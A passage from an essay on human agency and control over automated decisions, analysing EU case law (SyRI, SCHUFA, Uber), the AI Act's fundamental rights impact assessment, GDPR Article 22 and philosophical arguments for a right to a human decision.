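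Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a tribunal, and the Court of Justice has applied it to machine learning. An EU directive requires states to screen air passengers' data for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court let the directive stand but ruled out self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human intervention or review. The Court reasoned that people might be unable to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could deprive her of an effective remedy. It also required human review, but it restricted the software partly because the passenger must be able to defend herself in court. This reasoning reflects the view of agency as a condition for using other rights.

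### When a government may limit a right

Apart from dignity and a few other absolute guarantees, such as the ban on torture, Charter rights can be limited in favour of other interests. Under Article 52(1), a limitation must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and pursue a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI (System Risk Indication) is a good test case for this. Legislation from 2014 let municipalities, the tax authority, benefits agencies and other public bodies combine their data to look for fraud. A separate organisation replaced people's names with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. It then restored the identities of the people the model had flagged. Analysts at the social affairs ministry's inspectorate examined these cases and decided which ones to turn into risk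 reports. A report marked someone as worth investigating but did not itself stop their benefits.

Several civil society groups sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation had no binding effect because it breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The government did not appeal. The judges applied the Convention, read in the light of EU data protection principles, rather than Article 52(1), so what follows is partly a reconstruction.

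A legal basis must be public, and precise enough for people to foresee how the state may interfere with their rights. SyRI had a statute and a decree that listed 17 categories of data, including employment, tax, property, debt, education and health insurance. The list was so broad that the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, could hardly think of any personal data it left out. The legislation did not reveal the risk model or its indicators. The court did not decide whether the legislation was precise enough, because it found a breach on other grounds.

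The essence of a right is the part that no aim can justify taking away. In its 2015 *Schrems* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications would violate the essence of the right to private life. SyRI would probably pass this step, because it linked records that public bodies already held and did not read anyone's messages, and a person who later lost benefits could challenge that decision.

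The court accepted that SyRI had a legitimate aim, since fighting fraud serves the country's economic well-being. It also accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud.

The necessity requirement is harder to meet. Under Article 52(1), a measure is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would achieve the aim as well. An authority that suspects people of claiming a single person's allowance while living with someone might need their address records, but it seems unlikely to need their education records. The Hague court found too few safeguards to limit each project to the data it needed. No independent body had to check beforehand whether a particular project justified the intrusion.

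The last question is whether the benefit justifies the harm to the people concerned, and most of the court's reasoning addresses it. The state kept the risk model secret, partly because people might otherwise adapt their behaviour to it. It had no duty to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed, and people could not dispute a report they did not know about. The court was also concerned that authorities had used SyRI in so-called problem districts, where it might reinforce prejudice against poorer people and people with a migration background. Because the model was secret, the judges could not check whether it did. They concluded that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to strike a fair balance.

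The secrecy also hurt the government because the judges could not verify its claim that SyRI used a fairly simple decision tree and did not learn by itself. Whether that was true would matter a great deal today. The AI Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, and the Council of Europe's drafters draw the same line for their treaty. If SyRI were simple enough, it could fall outside both, but the Charter and the Convention would still apply because they cover interferences with rights whatever technology causes them.

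The court ruled against SyRI even though analysts looked at the flagged cases before issuing reports and officials still had to investigate before taking away anyone's benefits. The affected people had almost no agency, although the overseers did. The case seems to be the best evidence against treating a human in the loop as a substitute for the affected person's own ability to understand and contest a decision. However, it is one judgment by a national court of first instance, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

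### Where the Convention's test differs

The European Convention on Human Rights attaches separate conditions to particular rights, rather than using a single clause like Article 52(1) of the Charter. Under Article 8 of the Convention, an interference must be in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim on a closed list, which includes national security, economic well-being and the prevention of crime. Under the Charter, a limitation may serve any objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect other people's rights.

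The Convention also has no express requirement to respect the essence of a right, although the European Court of Human Rights sometimes uses the idea. It treats proportionality as part of necessity, whereas the Charter separates them. According to the Council of Europe's handbook, a restriction is necessary under the Convention when it answers a pressing social need, is proportionate and uses the least restrictive means. This is how the Hague court could move from assessing safeguards to assessing fair balance without announcing a new step.

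The Convention gives national authorities some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation, because they know local conditions better than judges in Strasbourg do. But in a 2008 case about British police keeping DNA samples, the European Court held that a state claiming a pioneering role in a new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance. The Hague judges applied this principle to SyRI.

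The differences between the Charter and the Convention rarely change the result. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, rights that also appear in the Convention have the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect people more. The bigger difference is that the Convention binds states in everything they do, while the Charter binds them only when they apply EU law.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

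SyRI's opponents could challenge it in court only after the state had built and used it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except when they use AI to run critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants would therefore have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants would not, even though the Act classes hiring as high-risk. This gap is strange, given how often people cite biased recruitment as a reason for such assessments.

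The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment when circumstances change. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, has to provide a template, and Rautio said in April 2026 that the Agency for Fundamental Rights was helping to develop it.

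The obligation begins on 2 December 2027, along with the other postponed rules for listed high-risk uses, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

In the meantime, a method exists for a different group, scientists seeking EU money for projects that involve AI. The Commission's research department issued it as a guide in May 2026. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but the document's legal notice states that it "does not constitute official EU guidance" and cannot create new obligations, so banks and benefits offices are free to ignore it. Its research is also a little old. Rijo notes that the websites it cites were last consulted in early 2024, and that it doesn't mention the changed dates.

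The method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it could affect, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to remedy. The method does not use numerical scores or average the ratings across rights.

In a hypothetical assessment of the software in Marta's city, the risk to privacy is low because the software uses only the information on the application form. The risk to social assistance is medium because the software wrongly refuses a few eligible families, most of whom the office pays within a week of discovering the mistake. The risk to the right to an effective remedy is very high because nobody can explain any refusal. This affects every refused applicant, each of whom may lose the chance to contest a serious decision, and the city would have to replace the software to fix it. The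 ratings are kept separate because an average would hide this last problem and make the system look acceptable.

Separate ratings also address a weakness in the older data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires this assessment for risky uses of personal data, and in theory it covers rights other than data protection. Mantelero found that in practice organisations pay those other rights little attention and justify their decisions in terms of data protection. An office could minimise the data it collects, encrypt everything and still refuse people without giving them any way to object.

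An assessment is weaker than the test in Article 52(1), however, because Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the system. Marta's city could record a very high risk, describe some countermeasures, notify the authority and go ahead, at least until the authority or a court intervened. The city would also be assessing its own project. Rautio observed that companies and administrations rarely have the expertise to assess fundamental rights, even when they want to. She wants them to involve legal, technical and social experts, listen to the people affected, and face independent supervision. Many of the bodies responsible for that supervision have received no extra staff or money for it.

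Article 27 gives affected people no right to take part in the assessment. The suggestion to consult them or their representatives appears only in a recital of the Act. Public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in a mostly public EU database, but a private bank does not have to. The complaint arrangements are most likely to give Marta some agency, and their value depends on whether the people who handle complaints can change the result.

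### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

Article 7 of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, requires states to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy wherever people develop or use AI. A July 2023 draft also included "human agency and oversight" in one optional version of the preamble (Digital Watch, *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)*, 2023), but negotiators left the phrase out of the final text.

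Article 7 is an instruction to governments and does not give individuals a right they can enforce. The Council of Europe's drafters deliberately kept this and the neighbouring principles general so that states could apply them flexibly. The explanatory report, which is not binding, says that people should have control over AI's impact on their lives. This statement is about as close as any official European text comes to active human agency.

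The treaty's provisions on remedies are more concrete. Article 14 requires states to give affected people enough information to contest decisions that AI made or "substantially informed". This covers more than a rule about solely automated decisions would. If SyRI had counted as AI, the provision could have covered a benefits decision an official made because of a risk report. But the duty applies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require remedies. The treaty also leaves out national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use.

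Governments can choose how far to apply the treaty's principles to private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply them directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's treaty record. The EU has declared that it will apply them through the AI Act, so a loan applicant in the EU will gain little from the treaty that EU law does not already give her.

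The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification in May.

The Framework Convention's principles might still influence courts. The legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that they can help to interpret and develop human rights standards. Judges could build on *Pretty v. United Kingdom*, a 2002 case about assisted suicide in which the European Court of Human Rights treated personal autonomy as a principle behind the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court has not yet ruled directly on AI, though, so an applicant who argued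 that an automated refusal violated her autonomy would be asking it to go beyond its existing case law.

### The United Nations resolution

The UN Human Rights Council did use the word "agency" in resolution 63/15, adopted on 6 October 2026. This was its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the preamble affirms that "human dignity and human agency should remain central" to how people design, use and govern AI. It also calls for meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies. It lists agency beside dignity without explaining how they relate, so it could support any of the three views.

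The 23 operative paragraphs call on states to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to take appropriate measures against its harms. Thirteen states sponsored the resolution, and the Human Rights Council adopted it without a vote. This suggests broad support, but states could agree easily because Council resolutions do not bind them and governments can decide which measures are appropriate.

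## The argument for human control, premise by premise

The UN resolution affirms human agency without giving an argument for it, as do most of the European texts. A fairly complete argument would run like this:

1. Automated decisions now shape interests that rights protect.
2. Subjecting a person to a decision she cannot influence or challenge wrongs her, even when the decision is correct.
3. Automated systems make errors and concentrate power in ways that affected persons cannot correct alone.
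4. Human control can prevent or repair these wrongs.
5. The costs of human control are proportionate to what it achieves.

Therefore, policy should preserve human control over such decisions.

Human control here includes both an overseer's power to override the software and an affected person's ability to have an official reconsider their case. A premise that supports one may not support the other.

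### The dignity version and the protective version

The list contains two arguments that people often treat as one. The dignity argument, which rests on premise 2, is that institutions owe people a say in decisions about them, whatever the result. The protective argument, which rests on premises 3 and 4, is that human control is worth having because it catches errors and restrains the organisations that run the software.

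The two versions lead to the same conclusion when software decides worse than people do, but to different conclusions when it decides better. Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 applications a month. Its officials used to get 80 wrong, and its new software gets 30 wrong. When officials review everything the software decides, they correct 10 of its errors but also overturn 25 correct decisions, which leaves 45 errors. On the protective version, the office should stop the reviews and spend the money on testing. On the dignity version, stopping the reviews would wrong all 1,000 applicants, including the 970 whose decisions were correct, if it left them with no say.

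These numbers are invented, but the disagreement they illustrate will grow as software improves. Each gain in accuracy weakens the protective version of the argument but does not affect the dignity version. Someone who defends human control by citing current error rates may soon have to abandon that defence.

### Premise 1: what automated decisions affect

Few people dispute that automated decisions affect important interests. Green (2021) observes that governments across the world use algorithms to make or inform consequential decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives welfare, employment and bail as examples. Huq thought machine decisions were feasible where an institution makes many similar decisions and has enough past data to make predictions. That covers benefits and hiring but excludes much of what courts decide at trial. Language models have since widened the range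 of feasible decisions, because they can also process letters and case files.

A loan applicant has rights against discrimination and against unfair use of her data, and a refusal can breach either of them. That is enough to make credit a valid example for the premise, even though nobody has a right to a loan.

Defining an automated decision is harder. Huq points out that people choose the type of model, select and label the training data, and maintain the system once it is running. Meg Leta Jones, who studies technology and law at Georgetown University, likewise argues that humans will always be in the loop. If any human contribution were enough, every system would satisfy a right to human involvement. Huq's solution is that the right has content only if it requires human judgement after the software has classified a particular person. This seems correct, because an engineer who set the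 refusal threshold two years ago cannot consider the letter that Marta, the housing applicant, sends today.

### Premise 2: correct decisions that nobody can challenge

A hypothetical machine judge rules on disputes between landlords and tenants. Senior judges have checked its work for ten years and found almost no mistakes. It orders a tenant named Lena to leave her flat, and the order is legally correct. The machine worked from the landlord's file and public records, so she had no chance to give her side beforehand, and she cannot appeal.

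In the next town, a human clerk named Weber issues trading permits. He refuses Omar's application because he dislikes people with foreign surnames. Omar appeals, a tribunal overturns the refusal, and Omar opens his shop four months late.

Weber plainly wronged Omar. If premise 2 is true, the court also wronged Lena, even though she got exactly what the law prescribes. Omar received a worse decision than Lena but had more agency over it. Anyone who cares only about results would probably prefer the machine to decide, especially since some of Weber's other victims will have given up without appealing.

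The cases differ in whether a human decides and in whether the person affected has a say. If Lena could challenge her eviction before a tribunal, much of the discomfort would go, even with the machine still in place. If an equally accurate human judge evicted her on the same file, without hearing her or allowing an appeal, much of the discomfort would remain. Her lack of a say therefore seems to matter more than the lack of a human judge.

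The lack of an appeal cannot be the whole problem either, because every legal system has a highest court whose rulings nobody can appeal. The parties in that court have at least had a hearing. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible as a claim about people who never get a say when it could make a difference. To reach a conclusion about *human* control, its defenders must also show that a human has to hear what those people say.

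#### Does the listener have to be human?

European law has long leaned towards accepting premise 2. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, compares the role of dignity in European and American data protection law on automated decisions. European law came to treat a human in the loop as a protection for the dignity of the person whose data a computer processes, while American law was more willing to see full automation as fair and objective. This history explains why premise 2 seems natural to EU lawmakers, but it cannot show that the premise is true. An American might object that Europeans have mistaken a local custom for a moral requirement.

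In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas offers an argument that does not depend on custom. He compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient may want the most accurate diagnosis and hardly care whether software produced it, but a defendant sentenced by a robot judge seems to lose something even if a human judge's sentence would have been more biased.

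In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) tries to explain what the defendant loses. He holds that the rule of law exists mainly to respect rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's desires, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the result. A court respects this capacity when it gives people reasons they could have used in planning their own conduct.

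Software can fail to give Lena such reasons in several ways. There may be no explanation of its ruling, or the manufacturer may keep the explanation secret. The explanation may be too technical for her to follow, or it may not be the kind that could justify the ruling. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture, and a program that predicts the outcome of patent cases partly from the names of the judges and law firms. Both could be right very often on grounds that don't justify their answers. The software might also print a sound legal justification that played no part in producing the ruling.

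This last problem has become the most important. Language models are much better than older systems at writing legal reasons in language a tenant can understand, but those reasons can still be rationalisations. The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks this doesn't matter. He would accept machine judges if their written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas objects that a justification that did not influence the decision is a kind of fool's gold.

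Tasioulas thinks that even if engineers solved all these problems, Lena would still lack a judge who is answerable to her, meaning someone who has committed himself to this particular ruling. He accepts that the people who chose to build and install the machine are responsible for it, but they answer for the system in general, to everyone it affects, and none of them decided that Lena should leave her flat. She would also lack what he calls reciprocity, where citizens and judges use the same capacity for reasoning to follow the same laws.

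The argument from answerability works well for judges but less well for mass administration. An official who confirms a refusal after one minute with the file, as Brandt did with Marta's, has signed the decision but can hardly answer for it. If Tasioulas is right about what people value, a rushed human signature doesn't give it to them.

#### Treating people as individuals

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, the computer scientist Reuben Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can provide individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly criticises courts' use of predictive algorithms, because the predictions draw on whole populations while the law is supposed to evaluate the individual.

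Huq replies that software can take in individual evidence and that people generalise all the time. An official who has read 5,000 applications will judge the next one partly by comparing it with the others. Huq also thinks that many decisions leave little room for individual judgement. If the law gives housing support to anyone earning less than 1,500 euros a month, Marta's life story is irrelevant and a hearing can only check her income. If it gives support to people in "serious need", she can argue that her circumstances qualify.

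He does find that statistics fall short for assigning blame, and he uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has better evidence in one respect, because she would have noticed if the screen had been another colour. The owner's kind of evidence may be good enough for predictions, but it is not good enough for blame. If nine out of ten people with Marta's profile had lied on their forms, that would not show that Marta lied.

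Huq argues that punishing people on statistical grounds does not deter them, since their own conduct makes no difference to whether they are punished. He adds that deterrence is the state's concern, so the individual has no complaint of her own. That last step is hard to accept, since an honest person fined because of other people's lies surely has a complaint, and a better one than the state's.

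Binns recognises that individual justice, which means treating every case on its own merits, can conflict with consistency and non-discrimination. An organisation may also apply human judgement unevenly. For example, a benefits office might give articulate applicants a careful hearing and let software decide everyone else's cases.

#### When people would rather have the machine

Huq also questions whether dignity favours human decision-makers. A person claiming benefits may find it degrading to explain her failings to a powerful stranger who might take a dislike to her. Submitting a form for software to assess would spare her this. He suspects that the demand for a human decision-maker is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which our children may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article, suggests that the public may one day call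 for AI to make government decisions.

Some people want a human to decide their case. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. These preferences conflict only if the law imposes one procedure on everybody. With a right to ask for a human, offenders could have a human judge, and a benefits claimant who wanted privacy could choose not to have a human review her file. A rule that an official must approve every decision would expose her file to a stranger even if she objected.

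Tasioulas has proposed a human right to a human decision, and Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, describes such a right as emerging in international law. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Tasioulas's research, presents it as a right to have a person review what an AI decided. It also asks whether the reviewer might be using a more powerful AI. If so, Lena would deal with a person who signs the decision, but the reasoning behind it could still come from a machine.

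### Are human officials any easier to understand?

One reply to the complaint that software is inscrutable is that people are inscrutable too. Nobody can observe Brandt's reasoning directly. He may not know why he distrusted an applicant, and he may have thought of the reasons in his letter afterwards. Huq concludes that humans and machines are opaque in different ways but to a roughly similar extent. He adds that a defendant without legal training may find criminal procedure as baffling as any algorithm.

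People are also inconsistent. Tasioulas cites a finding about American asylum cases from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Among judges assigned cases at random, one admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Sunstein argues that an algorithm would at least give identical applicants the same answer. This is true of an ordinary scoring model, but a language model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question.

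In one respect, software is easier to examine than a person. An auditor can change the surname on 10,000 old applications, run them again and count how many results change, which nobody can do with Weber. But the auditor needs access, which the deployer or the provider controls, and Marta has none. Such testing increases the agency of regulators and the city. With a human official, Marta could point out that he had overlooked her letter and ask him to read it.

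Tasioulas also replies that people understand one another partly because they share a human nature, and that a human judge who falls short of the ideal is at least capable of meeting it. But Omar gains nothing from the fact that Weber could have been fair.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) better answer the claim that human flaws justify machine decisions. They argue that automation often changes the decision itself, because it relies too heavily on what can be quantified. For example, an official judges whether a family is in serious need, while software trained on old files estimates something closer to whether the family resembles others that officials once classed as needy. If these tasks differ, a lower error rate at the software's task does not prove that the software is better at the official's. Solove and Matsumi also doubt that algorithms are ready for the moral and emotional side of judging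 people.

The comparison of opacity still weakens the dignity version. If Brandt is as hard to understand as the software, replacing the software with Brandt does not help Marta understand why she was refused. Omar got his permit because a tribunal could demand reasons and reverse the decision, and he would have needed the tribunal just as much if a machine had refused him. Premise 2 therefore supports contestation well. It supports requiring a human decision-maker most strongly where the decision assigns blame or depends on an open-ended standard, and only weakly where software applies a fixed rule to undisputed facts.

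Even Huq admits that he has no complete answer to the view that a state's legitimacy depends on letting people take part in decisions about them, though he doesn't find that view compelling.

### Premise 3: errors and power

Premise 3 is that the affected person cannot correct a machine's mistakes by herself. It does not require machines to make more mistakes than people, so it is compatible with the evidence Huq cites that machine-learning tools often make fewer on tasks both can do.

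Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into the result. Taylor could know that she was eligible, but she could not see or change what the software had found. Her case also shows that correcting an error can depend on luck when no procedure requires anyone to check the result.

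Software can spread a mistake further than a person can. A faulty rule in a program used by forty offices harms everyone it applies to, not just the people who come to Weber's counter. But because the program is centralised, the mistake is also easier to fix, since one correction can help all of them. This is why Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The system would have to use sound training data, meet ordinary standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality.

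Under Huq's proposal, an incorrect result is not by itself an injustice to the person it affects. In Taylor's case, the question would be whether the system that classified her was flawed. Criminal courts similarly accept that some innocent people will go to prison, because they require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. But the analogy supports Huq's proposal less than it seems to, because criminal courts also let defendants answer the charge and usually let them appeal.

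In the narrower, statistical sense, a score is "calibrated" if its predictions match how often the predicted outcome occurs. If a bank's software correctly gives 100 applicants an 86 per cent chance of repaying, about 86 of them would repay. A bank that refuses all 100 turns away about 86 people who would repay in order to avoid about 14 who would not. These refusals don't show that the score is badly calibrated. But one of the 86 might have started a better-paid job last week, and she needs someone who can take that into account.

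Huq would answer that the bank should add recent employment to its data, which would help every later applicant too. He is right that correcting one case at a time can leave a bad system in place. But better data next year does not get this applicant her loan. She also can't tell from a single refusal whether the system meets the required standard, so a right to a well-calibrated system makes her depend on auditors and regulators. By the standard of active human agency, that right would protect her better but give her hardly any more power.

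One problem with appeals is that the wrong people may use them. Huq imagines deserving Catherine Taylors and undeserving "Elizabeth Taylors" all asking for review from an official who cannot reliably tell them apart. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. If fallible reviewers give in to undeserving appeals, the total number of errors rises. This objection is serious when appeals are expensive or complicated, but weaker when the procedure is free and people who struggle with forms get help. Auditors can also use complaints to decide where to look, and Huq himself accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose faults in a system.

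The claim about power is more speculative, though plausible. Machine learning needs large amounts of data and computing, so governments and companies that are already powerful are best placed to use it. Automation also makes each use of power cheaper. A benefits agency that could afford to investigate 500 people a year by hand might screen half a million with software. Somebody also has to decide how the system's mistakes are distributed. Huq notes that the common measures of false positives generally cannot all be equal between groups, such as men and women, at the same time. Whoever picks the measure therefore makes a moral choice on behalf of people who may never hear about it.

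Huq shares the worry but doubts that individual rights would solve the problem. Scattered individuals would have to use those rights in ways that together shifted power, and he thinks experience with online privacy gives little reason to expect this. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly. The SCHUFA case suggests that he is a little too pessimistic, since one woman's complaint led to a ruling that matters to credit bureaus across the EU. But the case took years, so it hardly proves that individuals can manage alone. Taylor and SCHUFA therefore support premise 3, which holds that they cannot.

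### What would settle premises 4 and 5

Premise 4, that human control can prevent or repair these wrongs, is largely an empirical claim. Huq doubts it. Solove and Matsumi, though otherwise sceptical of automated decisions, agree that people often review algorithmic output badly. Green would require agencies to produce evidence for any form of human oversight they propose before adopting an algorithm.

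The most useful evidence would come from randomly assigning similar cases to software alone, to officials alone, and to officials who review the software's decisions. Researchers would need to count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn as well as the errors they catch, and see which groups gain or lose. To study contestation, they would need to know who appeals, how long appeals take, and how many people with good grounds never appeal. Cases with a clear right answer, such as whether an applicant's income is below the limit, are much easier to study than cases that turn on whether someone is in serious need.

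On the dignity version, a hearing may have value apart from accuracy, even if it seldom changes the result, since litigants often want to be heard even when their chances are poor. But the hearing must be able to change the result. If reviewers approve whatever the software proposes, or lack the authority to depart from it, human review fails as a remedy on the dignity version too.

Premise 5 concerns the drawbacks of human control: salaries, delays for other applicants, new errors and less consistent decisions. Human control should be compared with other uses of the same money. An office with 200,000 euros could hire reviewers, or it could pay for independent testing and cleaner records. Evidence of how much each option costs per wrong decision avoided would do much to settle the protective version of the argument.

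It would not settle the dignity version of the argument, because the hearing the office owes Lena or Marta is not just a way to reduce errors. But defenders of that version cannot ignore the disadvantages of human control unless they treat it as part of the inviolable dignity in Article 1 of the Charter. Tasioulas does not go that far. He accepts that a large enough gain in consistency or efficiency might justify a machine judge in some settings, and that governments would have to weigh each proposal separately.

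## The right not to be subject to a fully automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software takes alone. In 1978 France had already barred judges from basing any assessment of human behaviour on automated profiles, and barred officials and companies from relying on such profiles alone. A 1995 EU directive required every member state to adopt a version of the rule for officials and companies, and the GDPR replaced that directive in 2018.

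Under Article 22, people have the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated ..." if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

### The terms of Article 22

The GDPR does not define "decision". Sending a refusal letter and blocking a worker's account clearly count as decisions, but for years it was unclear whether producing a score does if somebody else acts on it.

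"Solely" means without meaningful human involvement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve the software's results without examining them. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. Brandt, the official who confirmed Marta's housing refusal after a minute, had the authority to overturn it. Whether his involvement was meaningful depends on what he did in that minute, which Marta has no way of finding out.

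A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal position, for instance by cancelling a contract or denying a benefit. The GDPR's recitals give automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Under the guidelines, it also matters how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes or discriminates against people. The personalised autoplay setting almost certainly has no such effect, and most targeted advertising doesn't either, although the authorities thought that targeting people in financial trouble with expensive loans might.

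As worded, Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with favourable effects as well as harmful ones. The EU's 2016 directive on police use of personal data refers to "adverse" legal effects, but Article 22 does not contain that word. It therefore also covers the automatic approval of a loan, though people rarely complain about how a decision in their favour was made.

Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on explicit consent. The contract exception matters most to companies, and its scope depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". Under the guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist because its staff could not read them all. Marta's city would need a law, since it has no contract with her and someone who needs housing support is hardly free to refuse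 consent. For sensitive data, such as health records, an organisation needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision are mandatory safeguards only under the contract and consent exceptions. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards of its own, but its drafters have more freedom in choosing them. A benefits claimant could therefore have weaker protection than a loan applicant.

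Article 22 can also leave people with fewer rights when a human really does consider their cases. Suppose an employer's software rejects job applicants by itself under the contract exception. A rejected applicant can demand that a person look at her case, and can contest the result. If the employer then assigns a conscientious recruiter to read every application alongside the software's score, the rejections are no longer solely automated and Article 22 stops applying. The next applicant gets a fairer hearing but loses the right to contest the result. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive largely avoids this problem for credit, because its right to a review covers assessments that merely involve automated processing.

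### A prohibition or a right to object

Lawyers long disagreed about whether this is a right to object or a prohibition. A right to object would allow a company to let software decide until somebody complained, while a prohibition would make the automation unlawful from the start unless an exception applied.

The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR supports reading it as a right to object rather than a prohibition. The article is in the chapter on individual rights and says that people "have the right", whereas the article on sensitive data expressly prohibits using such data. This reading would also suit people who prefer to be judged by software, since they could simply choose not to object.

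But the exceptions make little sense if a company may automate decisions until someone objects, because it would then not need to ask for explicit consent beforehand. In practice, people also cannot object to automation they don't know about.

The data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines treated Article 22 as a prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, calling the article a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person concerned invokes it. A regulator can therefore act against a company's whole system after a few complaints. The prohibition protects people who do nothing, so it adds to their safety more than to their agency, though people who prefer an automated decision can still consent to one.

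### When a score is a decision

The SCHUFA judgment arose after TeamBank refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a credit score and that the bank made the decision. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and the calculation was plainly automatic. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden judges had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was poor.

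The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a clerk's involvement at the bank could take the whole process outside Article 22. The applicant could still ask the bank about the score, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA could reply that it had made no decision.

As a result, a credit bureau must itself qualify for an exception. The contract exception is hard to apply, because the applicant's contract would be with the bank. Germany had a statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it complied with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question to them.

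The judgment does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. Suppose a screening company sends landlords a score for each prospective tenant. One landlord rejects everybody below 60. Another reads payslips and references, and uses the score only to break a tie. The score is a decision about the first landlord's applicants but not about the second's. The company therefore can't tell whether Article 22 applies to it without knowing how its customers use the scores, so it has to ask them or restrict their use by contract. This is inconvenient for the company, but otherwise the first landlord's applicants would have nobody to hold responsible.

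### Token human involvement

In April 2023, before the SCHUFA judgment widened the meaning of "decision", the Amsterdam Court of Appeal closely examined the meaning of "solely". It was ruling in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Several of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts because the company suspected them of fraud. Uber replied that people had made these decisions, since specialist staff investigated the suspicious behaviour its software flagged and had to agree before closing an account. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal judges concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had or how they had assessed the individual drivers, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first.

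In the Ola case, the appeal court applied Article 22 to automatic deductions from drivers' earnings and to the use of fraud scores. A deduction from one fare directly reduces what drivers earn, though they may not think of it as a decision about them.

The Uber ruling requires the company to prove that its reviewers took a meaningful part in the decision. This is sensible, since drivers cannot see how the fraud department works. The ruling also makes the reviewers' working conditions relevant to drivers' rights. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs records showing that its staff looked at evidence and were able to disagree with the software.

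### The 2026 Uber fine

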